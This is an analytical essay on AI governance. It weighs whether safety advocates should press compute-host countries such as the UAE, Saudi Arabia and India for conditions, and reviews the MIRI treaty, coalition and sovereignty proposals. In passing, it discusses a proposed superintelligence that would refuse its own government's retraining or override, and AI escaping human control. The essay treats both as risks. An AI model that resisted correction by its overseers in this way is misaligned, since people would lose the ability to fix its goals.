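1. Frontier developers and the US government need things that host countries control, such as land, electricity, permits and capital. Tom Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, advises middle powers to "leverage the fact that the US needs them to beat China". This premise is empirical and has the best evidence. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the UAE using its capital, energy and position to win concessions from the United States.
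2. A host can withhold these things or attach conditions to them, and the developer can't cheaply go elsewhere. This is empirical too, and it is the most disputed step, because American companies and the US government also have a hold on the chips.
3. The terms are still open. This is empirical and mostly true. Humain is still inviting bids for its Riyadh site, much of India's planned capacity is only a pledge, and Malaysia doesn't know who imports its chips. Where partners have already signed, as at Stargate UAE, the terms will be harder to change.
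4. Few people ask host governments for conditions aimed at catastrophic risk. This is empirical. The counts of organisations and grants support it fairly well for India and only weakly for the Gulf.
5. Some officials would agree if someone brought them a good case. This is empirical, but hardly anyone has tried it.
6. The conditions would lower the risk. This is only partly empirical, because it rests on a forecast. A strict host might make a developer more careful, or might send it to a laxer host.

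If all six hold, one more person or dollar may achieve more in Delhi or Abu Dhabi than in Washington.

A government could set modest conditions, such as requiring its data-centre tenants to report serious incidents, protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against theft, or publish a safety framework as G42 has done.

Because the conclusion is a comparison, it can be true even if Washington matters far more. Suppose that each additional person working on a government adds less than the one before, in proportion to the number already there. Then extra effort does more good in the host countries when

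$$\frac{V_{\text{host}}}{N_{\text{host}}} > \frac{V_{\text{Washington}}}{N_{\text{Washington}}}$$

where V is the difference a government's decisions could make to catastrophic risk, and N is the number of people already trying to influence them. Take 400 people in Washington and 10 in the host countries, which are invented figures. The hosts would then need only a fortieth of Washington's influence for the eleventh person there to be the better investment.

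The formula also shows where the argument is fragile. If the hosts' influence is close to zero, a shortage of people working there can't make up for it. The formula overrates the first few arrivals, since someone who arrives in Riyadh without contacts will achieve less than someone who joins a working team. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first two premises, and the people who defend them have quite different kinds of influence in mind.

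### A part in writing the rules

Sumaya Nur Adan made the diplomatic version of the argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. At the time, the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI held most of the important discussions on AI governance. Few poorer countries belonged to any of them, although India belonged to the Global Partnership.

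Adan accepts some reasons to keep the talks small. A few similar countries agree sooner, and most of the dangerous models come from a few countries. Rules agreed by a small group can also spread. Many countries copied the EU's data protection law, and the OECD's plan for a minimum corporate tax rate grew to include more than 130 countries.

Adan replies that AI capabilities also spread. Training gets cheaper, knowledge circulates, and an agreement among a dozen countries fails once others can do what it forbids. Her best example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs little compute. If one country lets its developers publish a dangerous tool of this kind, everyone else is exposed. An agreement therefore needs wide membership eventually, and she expects countries that took part from the start to be more committed to it.

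She also warns that an early text may include terms that latecomers will never accept. For example, poorer countries may see a heavy emphasis on stopping the spread of technology as a brake on their development. A government whose national plan depends on several gigawatts of data centres would probably see a cap on compute the same way.

Excluded countries could also turn to China. Adan pointed to China's Belt and Road investments and to its announcement of an AI study group within BRICS, the bloc of large emerging economies. India is a founding member of BRICS and the UAE joined in 2024, so two of the main compute hosts already belong to a group in which China is the largest power.

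The historical cases she cites support her less well. She suggests that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement faltered because rich countries negotiated them among themselves and the countries left out grew suspicious. But the investment agreement collapsed in 1998 after France, a negotiating country, pulled out, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests across Europe. India had criticised the counterfeiting agreement but couldn't have stopped it. Both cases show that closed negotiations provoke opposition, though the decisive opposition came from within the negotiating countries.

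Since 2023, host governments have been invited to AI summits, and India has held one itself. The part of Adan's argument that is still useful therefore concerns what their delegates know and ask for when they attend, rather than how they vote.

Her argument is also about the Global South in general. It applies to Brazil or Nigeria as much as to Saudi Arabia, and gives no special reason to care which countries host the data centres.

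### Inspectors in the data centres

Data centres are central to a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft, with commentary. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to make such systems safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

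Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of operations used in training, which is easier to measure. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Meta used 38 times as many operations as the 10²⁴ limit to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

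A limit on training is only useful if someone can check it. The draft therefore requires every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather them. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because so few chips could reach the ceiling only very slowly. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 50% utilisation:

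$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

G42 and Humain are each allowed 35,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 88,000 H100s, or about 5,500 times the largest group that could go undeclared. On the same assumptions, either company would pass 10²⁴ operations in a little over three hours if it had all these chips in one place.

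Inspectors at a declared site would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and examine the operator's record of what the chips were doing, which they could check by rerunning parts of it. They could also require slow connections between chips, so that the site could serve users but could hardly train a large model. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

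A host country's control over its territory matters even if a foreign company owns every chip. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth of that size. A government that stayed out of the treaty couldn't conceal Stargate UAE, but it could keep inspectors out, and heat and power readings taken from outside the site give only clues about what the chips are doing.

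A country outside the treaty could do other damage. In a separate post about holdouts, MIRI expects companies in member states to move forbidden research abroad, and a few of the scarce people who can advance frontier AI to follow it. Less careful companies outside the treaty would undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining. Each holdout also adds to the cost of monitoring, and members with their own chips might abandon the treaty if they suspected that an outsider was close to superintelligence.

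Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before the leading Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the US and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. That estimate is the main reason to care about third countries, and MIRI calls it "vital that countries currently possessing very large numbers of advanced AI chips join".

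Research outside the treaty would gradually undo the limit on operations. Better methods have been cutting the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. After three more years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which isn't far below the big Llama run.

Under the draft, members would sell no AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that refused to join, and those countries' existing chips would wear out. Members could also refuse to import their AI services. Sanctions would come next, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against a project heading for superintelligence. Members could keep running existing models and buying chips, and some would get access to shared computing clusters. The UAE and Saudi Arabia already depend on American chips, so they would have strong reasons to join.

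Host countries would have little say after signing. The draft gives control to an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Other governments may recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and first hand over or disable all its large clusters. A host's leverage would therefore be greatest before it signed. Scher and colleagues expect the council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", so a government with several large sites could ask for a seat as a condition of joining.

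Their commentary also mentions a more unusual role for third countries, which the draft doesn't adopt. The superpowers could place important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if either superpower broke away. The Gulf states are in some ways plausible hosts, since they have sites, power and working relations with both Washington and Beijing. But each superpower would need to trust that the other couldn't pressure the host, and both Gulf governments rely on the United States for their defence.

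The proposal's main weakness is political. Scher and colleagues say the will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and they expect that nearly all other states would join if Washington and Beijing led it. If they are right, persuading Delhi or Riyadh early would change little. The better reason to approach hosts now is to prepare for a treaty. The same researchers recommend that governments begin to track AI chips and share the locations of large data centres, and a host can do both before any treaty exists. Malaysia would gain from such a register even if no treaty followed.

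### Pressure on the superpowers

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, start from the opposite assumption in a paper on what middle powers could do if neither superpower wanted to stop.

Its starting point is the "Vassal's Wager", a strategy that the same researchers named in an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. A middle power can't compete in a race to superintelligence or make the leaders stop, so it may ally with one superpower and hope that this superpower wins and then respects its ally's independence. Chatham House describes a similar strategy in milder terms: a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The UAE's partnership with OpenAI and its reliance on American chips look a lot like this strategy.

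The wager pays off only if the chosen superpower develops advanced AI first, keeps control of what it builds, and honours its promises once it no longer needs allies. Even if each had an independent 70% chance, all three would happen only about 34% of the time. The ally has hardly any influence over whether the superpower keeps control of its AI, which is the condition that matters for catastrophic risk.

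The researchers also considered whether a middle power could stop a superpower alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay one by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but the researchers expect the superpowers to build replacements within a few years. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) cites a precedent from 2019, when Japan restricted exports to South Korea and the buyers designed around the chokepoint. Nuclear weapons, which India has, aren't much better, because a threat to use them offers no intermediate steps and it would be hard to define when an AI programme had triggered it.

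They propose a coalition whose members would accept limits and inspections of the kind in MIRI's draft and put growing pressure on everyone who didn't. It would begin with controls on exports of AI hardware and software and on imports of AI services from non-members. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the members would move together to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases they could treat the research as comparable to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would specify beforehand which kind of research triggers which response, so that outsiders know what to expect and no member has to act, or face retaliation, alone.

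No government would face these consequences at first, because the agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Governments could sign and see who else had signed before they provoked anyone.

That rule makes India far more important than the Gulf. India has almost 18% of the world's people and about 3.5% of its output at market exchange rates. The European Union has roughly 18% of the output and between 5 and 6% of the people, so together the two would just pass both thresholds. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's population, so without India they would need several more large countries to join. Saudi Arabia and the UAE together would add about half a percentage point of population and not much more than one percentage point of output, but they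 could offer data centres and money.

The researchers hope that the superpowers would eventually have more reason to join the coalition than to stay out. Once it was large enough, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. They admit that this works only if it happens early. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept almost any temporary economic loss, leaving the coalition with only its more dangerous options.

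Compute hosts and the countries that supply the chip industry could contribute at different points. The division below follows from what each group controls:

| Step | Compute hosts | Chip-supply countries |
|---|---|---|
| Admit inspectors | Each host decides for sites on its territory | They decide for chip factories as well as data centres |
| Limit training at home | Possible through permits, power supply and conditions on tenants | Possible in the same way |
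| Refuse AI services from non-members | India's large market would matter most | Japan and the EU have large markets too |
| Withhold chips and the machines that make them | Only by stopping re-exports, for example from Malaysia | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to lead |
| Impose sanctions and embargoes | The Gulf states could also withhold investment and energy | Possible, at a high cost to their exporters |
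| Use force | Very dangerous against a nuclear power | Equally dangerous |

Host countries can't take the most powerful economic step, restricting the supply of advanced chips, on their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features of these chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and MIRI adds that two Korean companies and one American one dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Without the Netherlands and Taiwan, a coalition of compute hosts could close its own sites but couldn't slow construction in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Even the Dutch would be constrained, because Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* points out that US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made in other countries.

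Members would risk different things, depending on what they rely on. The UAE could lose its chip supply, and its stakes in American developers would probably lose value if the coalition succeeded in stopping them. India would risk losing its American-owned data centres and its access to the best models. The Netherlands could lose much of ASML's business. Any member that took the right of self-defence seriously would risk war with the United States or China, and several members rely on the United States for protection against other countries.

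The plan's critics focus on this list. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan an all-in strategy that leaves no way out and rewards whoever defects. In an online discussion, one defender of the plan answered a similar objection by conceding that Washington could pressure members one at a time, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. He thought the commitment would hold only if leaders truly believed that superintelligence threatened their country's existence, even in the best case. The officials who spoke about safety in Delhi in February gave no sign of believing that.

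### Bargaining for protection

In an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, Davidson assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence. He considers how other countries can avoid being at the mercy of the US government, rather than how to stop the race. Countries that host compute have more to offer in this plan than in a coalition that imposes sanctions.

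He first wants middle powers to keep as much economic and military power as they can while AI is advancing quickly. He thinks they should offer frontier developers secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models, buy large stakes in those companies, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. They should also keep open the option of turning to China, because they can't bargain without an alternative. Later they might demand switches that would let them disable American data centres if the United States broke its side of the deal.

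Access to frontier models can be cut off suddenly. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. A contract between a host country and a developer wouldn't have prevented this, because the US government wouldn't have been a party to it. A guarantee of access would be worth little unless it also bound the US government.

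Davidson's more ambitious proposal is for middle powers to insist that developers build superintelligence that refuses to help the United States attack them or interfere with their independence. He thinks Washington might accept, since it could still become enormously rich and would gain the cooperation of countries it needs. The demand might be temporary, covering perhaps two years. Governments could begin with smaller demands, such as access to the written rules that govern AI models in the US government and a requirement that military AI obey international law.

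The promise would be hard to make binding. The American government could retrain the system, replace it with a newer one, or change the law. A promise that survived all of this would leave no human able to override the AI on that point, which Davidson himself calls an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". Verification would be equally hard, because inspectors would have to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could defeat the safeguard, and inspecting the training run wouldn't settle that.

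The demand could increase catastrophic risk. An AI that nobody can correct is close to what people mean by a lasting loss of human control, and if its makers had got its goals wrong, nobody could fix them. One reader of the essay objected that making superintelligence safe at all is the main problem, and that no country's share of the future is worth a higher chance of failing at it. The smaller demands don't carry this danger. For example, a government that asked to see the rules for military AI would give outsiders information they now lack and would leave people in charge.

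Davidson wrote mainly with liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea in mind. One reason he gives for helping middle powers is that it would put more of the world's power in democratic hands, which applies to India but not to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. He also warns that alerting middle powers to superintelligence may bring it sooner, which anyone planning to brief these governments should consider. If a ministry in Riyadh became convinced that superintelligence was important, it might ask for safety conditions or order more chips.

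## The case against treating host countries as a lever

Every plan for using host countries depends on their governments having some leverage over American or Chinese developers. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk doubt that any government outside the US and China has that leverage or could get it in time. Some of them conclude that the field should focus on Washington, Beijing and the AI companies. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, shares the doubt but still wants safety advocates to work in other countries, to prepare them for AI that others build.

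### Washington, Beijing and the companies first

People who hold the first view seldom argue for it at length. Their view shows mostly in where they work and what they fund, as with Open Philanthropy's preference for American policy. Leicht sets out the usual reasoning in *The Awareness Gap* in order to dispute it. On this reasoning, the United States and China have far more compute, talent and state capacity than anyone else, so getting those two governments' policies right gets most of the world order right too.

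Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to stating the view in full in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence and saw China as the only serious rival. He treated the Gulf states mainly as a security problem, because he didn't want the largest AI clusters built in Middle Eastern autocracies. On this view, host countries do matter, but Washington makes the important decision, which is where the chips may go.

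Companies are spending so much on AI that a host government that refused a project would hold up only a small part of the world's compute. US private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

The people who know how to train a frontier model are also concentrated in a few companies, many of them around San Francisco. A researcher who improves the tests that one of these companies runs before release affects every data centre where the model later runs, whether in Riyadh or Texas. The 2025 count found only about 1,100 people in the AI safety field, so each one who spends two years learning how an Indian ministry works is a real loss to other safety work.

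Two years may also be too long. Leicht told the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that politicians will always understand the situation at least a few months after they needed to act. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years would be unlikely to start with a capital where they know nobody.

I expect holders of this view would also argue that safety conditions reach further when the United States sets them. Washington licenses chip exports to the Gulf, so a condition that advocates won in Washington could bind G42 and Humain as well as American companies, whereas a condition set by Abu Dhabi would bind only facilities in Abu Dhabi.

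The argument so far considers only how much a government decides, and leaves out how crowded Washington already is and how little its present administration wants to regulate AI. Leicht himself objects that the view assumes other countries won't react. *The Awareness Gap* describes countries that realise late how much AI matters and accept Chinese data centres on ruinous terms, try to slow AI down by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, or lose jobs to foreign AI that they can't tax. Each of these could make the contest between Washington and Beijing more dangerous. But none of them suggests that Delhi could change how an American company trains its models, and Leicht agrees on that point with the people he criticises.

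### Leicht's argument, step by step

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published on 22 January 2026, begins with what safety organisations do abroad. They promote national laws, ask governments to press Washington and Beijing, design ways to put economic pressure on the United States, and collect signatories for a treaty. In each case they want to use one country to change what developers do in another.

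He counts consumer-market rules among these attempts. Formally, the EU sets conditions for selling a model in Europe and doesn't tell an American company how to train it. But if Europe is too big a market to give up and a separate European model is too expensive, the company has to change how it develops the model everywhere. This is called the "Brussels effect", and its best-known success is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

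Leicht first argues that such rules work only while they attract little attention. Mid-level officials agree on technical provisions, companies hire staff to comply, and by the time senior politicians notice, the system is hard to undo. This approach gets harder with each use because opponents learn to object earlier. Heads of government now discuss AI, and the US administration watches what foreign regulators demand of American technology companies. He doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome foreign rules either.

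His main evidence is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. He concedes that the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models is an effective tool. But he expects that a frontier developer would ask the US government to step in as soon as a rule hurt it. He also doubts that the transparency Europe won adds much to SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

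Specialists in EU law disagree about how strong the Brussels effect is for AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides. Some think it is weaker than it was for the GDPR, which forced companies to rebuild their systems, because an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documents for Europe. Others point out that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide than to keep a separate version for each market. If the second group is right, Europe has already achieved more than Leicht acknowledges, though American pressure could still undo this.

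The argument's next step is that the United States won't accept outside control. AI is divisive in American politics, defying foreign regulators wins votes easily, and the government regards its freedom to develop AI as a strategic necessity. Leicht applies this to the Call for Red Lines, a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Its supporters hope that governments will turn to the text once the public starts to care. He thinks that most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI haven't heard of it, and that the UN can't act against a major power's wishes anyway.

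The June 2026 directive that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models is consistent with this. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, writes that American officials acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and didn't seriously consider how the directive would affect allies. This is good evidence that allies can't rely on Washington, but weaker evidence about whether Washington would bargain, since no ally had yet made a deal that gave American companies a reason to defend that ally's access.

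The strategy also exposes safety advocates in the United States to the charge that they want to import European and internationalist government. Leicht thinks that announcing it so loudly has made it harder to get treaties that might have constrained American companies as a side effect. Advocates elsewhere are asking their own governments to use scarce influence over the United States to benefit the whole world. European safety groups were slow to support Europe's own data centres, partly because another developer might join the race, and Leicht thinks positions like this make people less willing to listen to them on subjects where they could be useful.

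He treats the coalition plan from Conjecture and ControlAI as the extreme case, one that would offend both the governments asked to join and the Americans it targets, but he says the damage from it hasn't spread so far. He cites no polling and no ministry that has stopped listening to a safety group. The claimed loss of credibility is the judgement of someone who knows these circles well, and it might be right, but it is the least documented step of the argument.

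Some of the disagreement is about goals. Leicht (March 2026) called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. Readers who think only a halt is enough have less reason to accept his advice, because they may prefer a small chance of a halt to a good chance of everything Leicht wants.

### What he would do instead

Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers cope with AI once it arrives. He offers four reasons why this is safety work.

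He puts misuse first, expecting criminals and terrorists to target rich countries whose governments have paid little attention to AI. A worried government outside the United States can't regulate the models, as Washington might, so it would have to pay for defences, which could also help other countries. He particularly wants these states to speed up protective technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding software flaws before attackers do. Several of them are rearming and have money for security.

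The second reason is economic. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the government can tax the companies that profit, but other countries may lose jobs while the profits go to California. Leicht thinks a gap of ten percentage points in growth rates would threaten a country's existence in a way that today's gap of three does not.

Leicht's third reason is the risk of war and panic. New military technology that reaches some countries before others can start conflicts, because one side thinks it has a temporary advantage or the other fears that its chance is about to pass. A desperate country might also try to stop AI altogether by disrupting the chip supply chain. Leicht calls this economically suicidal and counts it as a danger. Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who want an orderly halt, might see the same threat as a reason for Washington to negotiate.

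The last reason is that governments make fewer mistakes of every kind when they think clearly about AI. Safety advocates should therefore help write national strategies, even if these governments then care less about regulating developers. A country that became strong this way might still influence AI development one day.

He thinks the programme would need new organisations because governments will remember what the old ones proposed. He wants mentorship schemes to accept people who study their own country's interests, and he complains that many able people who want to help at home end up doing US-focused work. Major funders could do for middle powers what they did for American national security policy, where they paid established institutions to hire people who understand AI.

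How much this lowers catastrophic risk depends on which catastrophe one expects. Better defences would save lives in an AI-assisted pandemic or a large cyberattack, but would do little about a system that escapes its makers' control in an American laboratory. Mass unemployment is terrible, but it would count as a catastrophe here only if it led to mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and the route Leicht describes, through collapse and conflict, has several uncertain steps. So his programme is much more attractive to someone who fears misuse and war than to someone who mainly fears misaligned superintelligence.

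Part of the case rests on ordinary economic policy. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. To do that, they need access to the best models. Leicht, like Davidson, would secure it by offering developers data centres. He suggests about a gigawatt within one to two years, in return for the release of new models there on the same terms as in the United States. He prefers a contract with the company to one with the US government, because the company would then have its own reason to lobby against export restrictions.

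The trade depends on building quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a doubling of electricity prices would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay. Moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much as the delay, and losing typical state tax breaks about 60% as much. If war slowed construction in the UAE by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth place in the comparison. These figures suggest which safety conditions a host could impose and remain attractive. A duty to report serious incidents wouldn't delay construction, but a year-long safety review before the site opened would remove most of the host's advantage.

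### The $500 billion project

In June 2026, after the cut-off of Anthropic's models, Leicht estimated that allied democracies would need a jointly owned frontier developer, costing about $500 billion over four years, to stop depending on American AI. He warns that his figures may be well off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
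| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Purchase of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The staff budget covers a little over 3,000 people, so each would cost around $20 million over the four years. Much of that would pay them to leave American companies and give up their shares, and Leicht openly says the project would hire them partly for the trade secrets they know.

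Leicht would start the coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, though he expects all three to prefer their ties with Washington for now. Members would commit money that they couldn't take back, because the United States would try to buy them off one at a time. The coalition's weakest point is its supply of chips, which Washington could refuse to export. To counter this, Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials, which would give Nvidia a reason to argue the coalition's case.

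This seems inconsistent with his January essay, in which he dismissed attempts to use such leverage on American AI, but the request here is smaller. The coalition would ask the United States to keep selling chips to a project that many Americans wouldn't take seriously, and would leave American developers alone. He thinks outsiders can get small things from Washington if they bring something it needs, but can't get it to slow its own developers down.

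The plan also goes against Leicht's earlier advice. In February, his *Import Imperatives* warned countries against building their own models at all costs, and recommended buying access from several suppliers while keeping some weaker domestic models in reserve. He still prefers that approach and expects the big project never to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that no treasury would currently agree to pay its share. According to Reed (2026), who conducted the interview, Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

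Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could match American spending, and the figures support this. Leicht's project would spend $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies plan to spend in 2026. He replies that most of their spending goes on serving customers, whom the project wouldn't have at first. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply on another Substack newsletter, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on sovereign AI but worries that it may become a case for doing nothing, since Leicht rules out anything smaller.

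One smaller option he rules out is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders and publishes its models. He told 80,000 Hours that this would give the US government about four months to defend against each dangerous new capability before every terrorist had it. This is a serious safety objection to having a Gulf or Indian developer publish open models near the frontier.

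Leicht bases his case for the full project on sovereignty and hardly discusses its effect on catastrophic risk. He thinks a state-backed developer, with less need to chase consumers, would avoid some of the most harmful products. But the project would also add a competitor near the frontier, and governments that had spent $500 billion to catch up would be very reluctant to slow down. To someone who believes that racing is the main danger, the project looks worse than the dependence it is supposed to end.

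The compute hosts have only a small part in it. The 70,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 would be about 2% of the total. Leicht's candidates for hosting data centres include Australia, Canada and Norway. Countries outside the core could pay for guaranteed access in a tier below the members, without full voting rights. That sounds like a possible offer to a Gulf sovereign wealth fund, though he doesn't name one.

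### A monarchy that owns data centres

Leicht roughly equates middle powers with the G20 without the United States and China, a group that includes India and Saudi Arabia but not the UAE. But most of his examples are European, and the steps of his argument change for a Gulf monarchy.

Working quietly through mid-level officials was never possible in the UAE, because presidents and princes have handled the chip deals from the beginning. The UAE also couldn't do much with market rules, because no developer would redesign a model to keep about 11 million residents as customers. It does have sites, power and money, and it can write conditions into contracts. A clause in a contract between G42 and a developer attracts much less attention from American voters than a European law does, so this may be one of the few places where Leicht's low-profile method could still work, although the US officials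 who license the chips would probably read the clause.

Washington's power to refuse is greater here than in Europe, since the data centres can't run without its permission. Leicht nonetheless describes the UAE in *The Awareness Gap* as the one middle power that had done serious AI diplomacy in the open. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on chip imports. According to Leicht, the Trump administration scrapped the scheme chiefly to make an export deal with the UAE possible. A year or so later he told 80,000 Hours that the UAE "couldn't ask for much", because even getting the chips was a stretch. These statements can both be true, because the UAE won a concession from Washington that Nvidia also wanted, and nothing suggests it could have won one that American companies disliked.

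An organisation that works with Abu Dhabi may lose credibility in Washington. Critics there may accuse it of working for an autocracy with business ties to China, rather than of importing European regulation.

Parts of Leicht's alternative programme fit the Gulf better than others. The economic argument for it is weak there, because the Emirati state has oil income and, through MGX, shares in several frontier developers, so it stands to gain from some of the profits that other countries will miss. The danger of war is real, since Iran has named the planned campus as a target, but the remedies are air defence and dispersed sites, which AI risk organisations know little about. Defence against misuse is more promising. A rich government that can decide quickly could pay for disease surveillance or better software security on a scale that charities can't, though it could also use some of the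 same tools to watch its critics. Leicht's appeal to the national interest works best where citizens have some say in defining it.

### India

India looks more like the countries Leicht has in mind. It has regulators, courts, elections and a huge number of AI users, so it could try to set terms for entering its market. It would run into the same American resistance as Europe but have less leverage, because the average Indian user almost certainly brings in less money than a European one. A developer would therefore lose less revenue by holding back its newest model from India.

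The Indian government doesn't seem to want such a fight either. Sinha (2026) wrote in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, during the February summit, that the shift from safety and regulation towards innovation, which he had seen in Paris a year earlier, had reached its logical conclusion. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) trace the same path from safety to "impact" in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India. This supports Leicht's advice to start from what a government already cares about.

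India also faces acute forms of the problems he wants to solve. Its IT and outsourcing companies employ more than five million people. Many of them do work that AI can increasingly do, and their clients could switch to an American AI model. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so if military AI led either to strike early, the result could be catastrophic in the strictest sense.

Indian ministries and foreign foundations already fund work on deepfakes, bias, inclusion and jobs, so an AI risk organisation with the same agenda would add little. The neglected parts of Leicht's programme in India are defence against biological and cyber attacks and the risk of military escalation. These are also closest to what safety organisations usually study, so a group could follow his advice in India without changing its subject much.

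### Replies to Leicht

Leicht's essay set off a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a Canadian reader wrote that the essay was the first thing to offer a useful role in AI safety that didn't require a job at an American organisation. This is only one person, but Leicht says the field is losing people like this.

The sharpest objection came from Anthonio Oladimeji, who is trying to connect African researchers with the rest of the field through AI Safety Nigeria. He had started an earlier exchange with *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*. In his view, Leicht is writing about countries like Canada and Britain, which have working institutions, technical capacity and enough economic weight for frontier developers to notice their interests. Nigeria has 220 million people, but almost none of them take part in deciding how to govern AI. Its first problem is gaining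 a say before the rules are settled.

Oladimeji agrees with much of the essay. He finds that Nigerian officials hear talk of human extinction as abstract and foreign, but respond at once to the fear that foreign AI companies will take the value of Nigerian work and data. He disagrees that advocates must choose between these concerns. He argues that an official who understands how AI can escape oversight will protect Nigerians better and contribute more to an international negotiation.

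His point about institutions applies less to the compute hosts than to Nigeria. India has them, and the Gulf governments are wealthy and can act fast. All three already have seats in the main international discussions. But the Gulf lacks independent organisations for an outsider to work with, and neither Leicht nor Oladimeji has a solution to that. His second point does apply. The same briefing on AI-assisted bioweapons could help an Indian health ministry prepare and make an Indian diplomat more useful in Geneva, so the trade-off between the two kinds of work may be smaller than Leicht thinks, at least in time and money. They conflict mainly when an organisation publicly asks a country to act against the United States.

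Schwab and colleagues reply with a survey of rules in twenty jurisdictions, including India and the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. They accept that middle powers acting alone can't write binding treaties for frontier developers. They think these countries can set up what such treaties would need, such as bodies that test models and channels for reporting incidents, and can do much of this before any agreement exists. They observe that most of the rules already concern how people use AI, so governments have largely made the change that Leicht recommends.

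One argument for training inspectors and writing reporting rules even without a treaty is timing. Schwab and colleagues cite Chatham House's view that real international coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. Leicht thinks the opportunity to constrain American developers from abroad has passed. A crisis could bring it back for a few months, but a government that had no trained inspectors or reporting rules by then would have little to offer.

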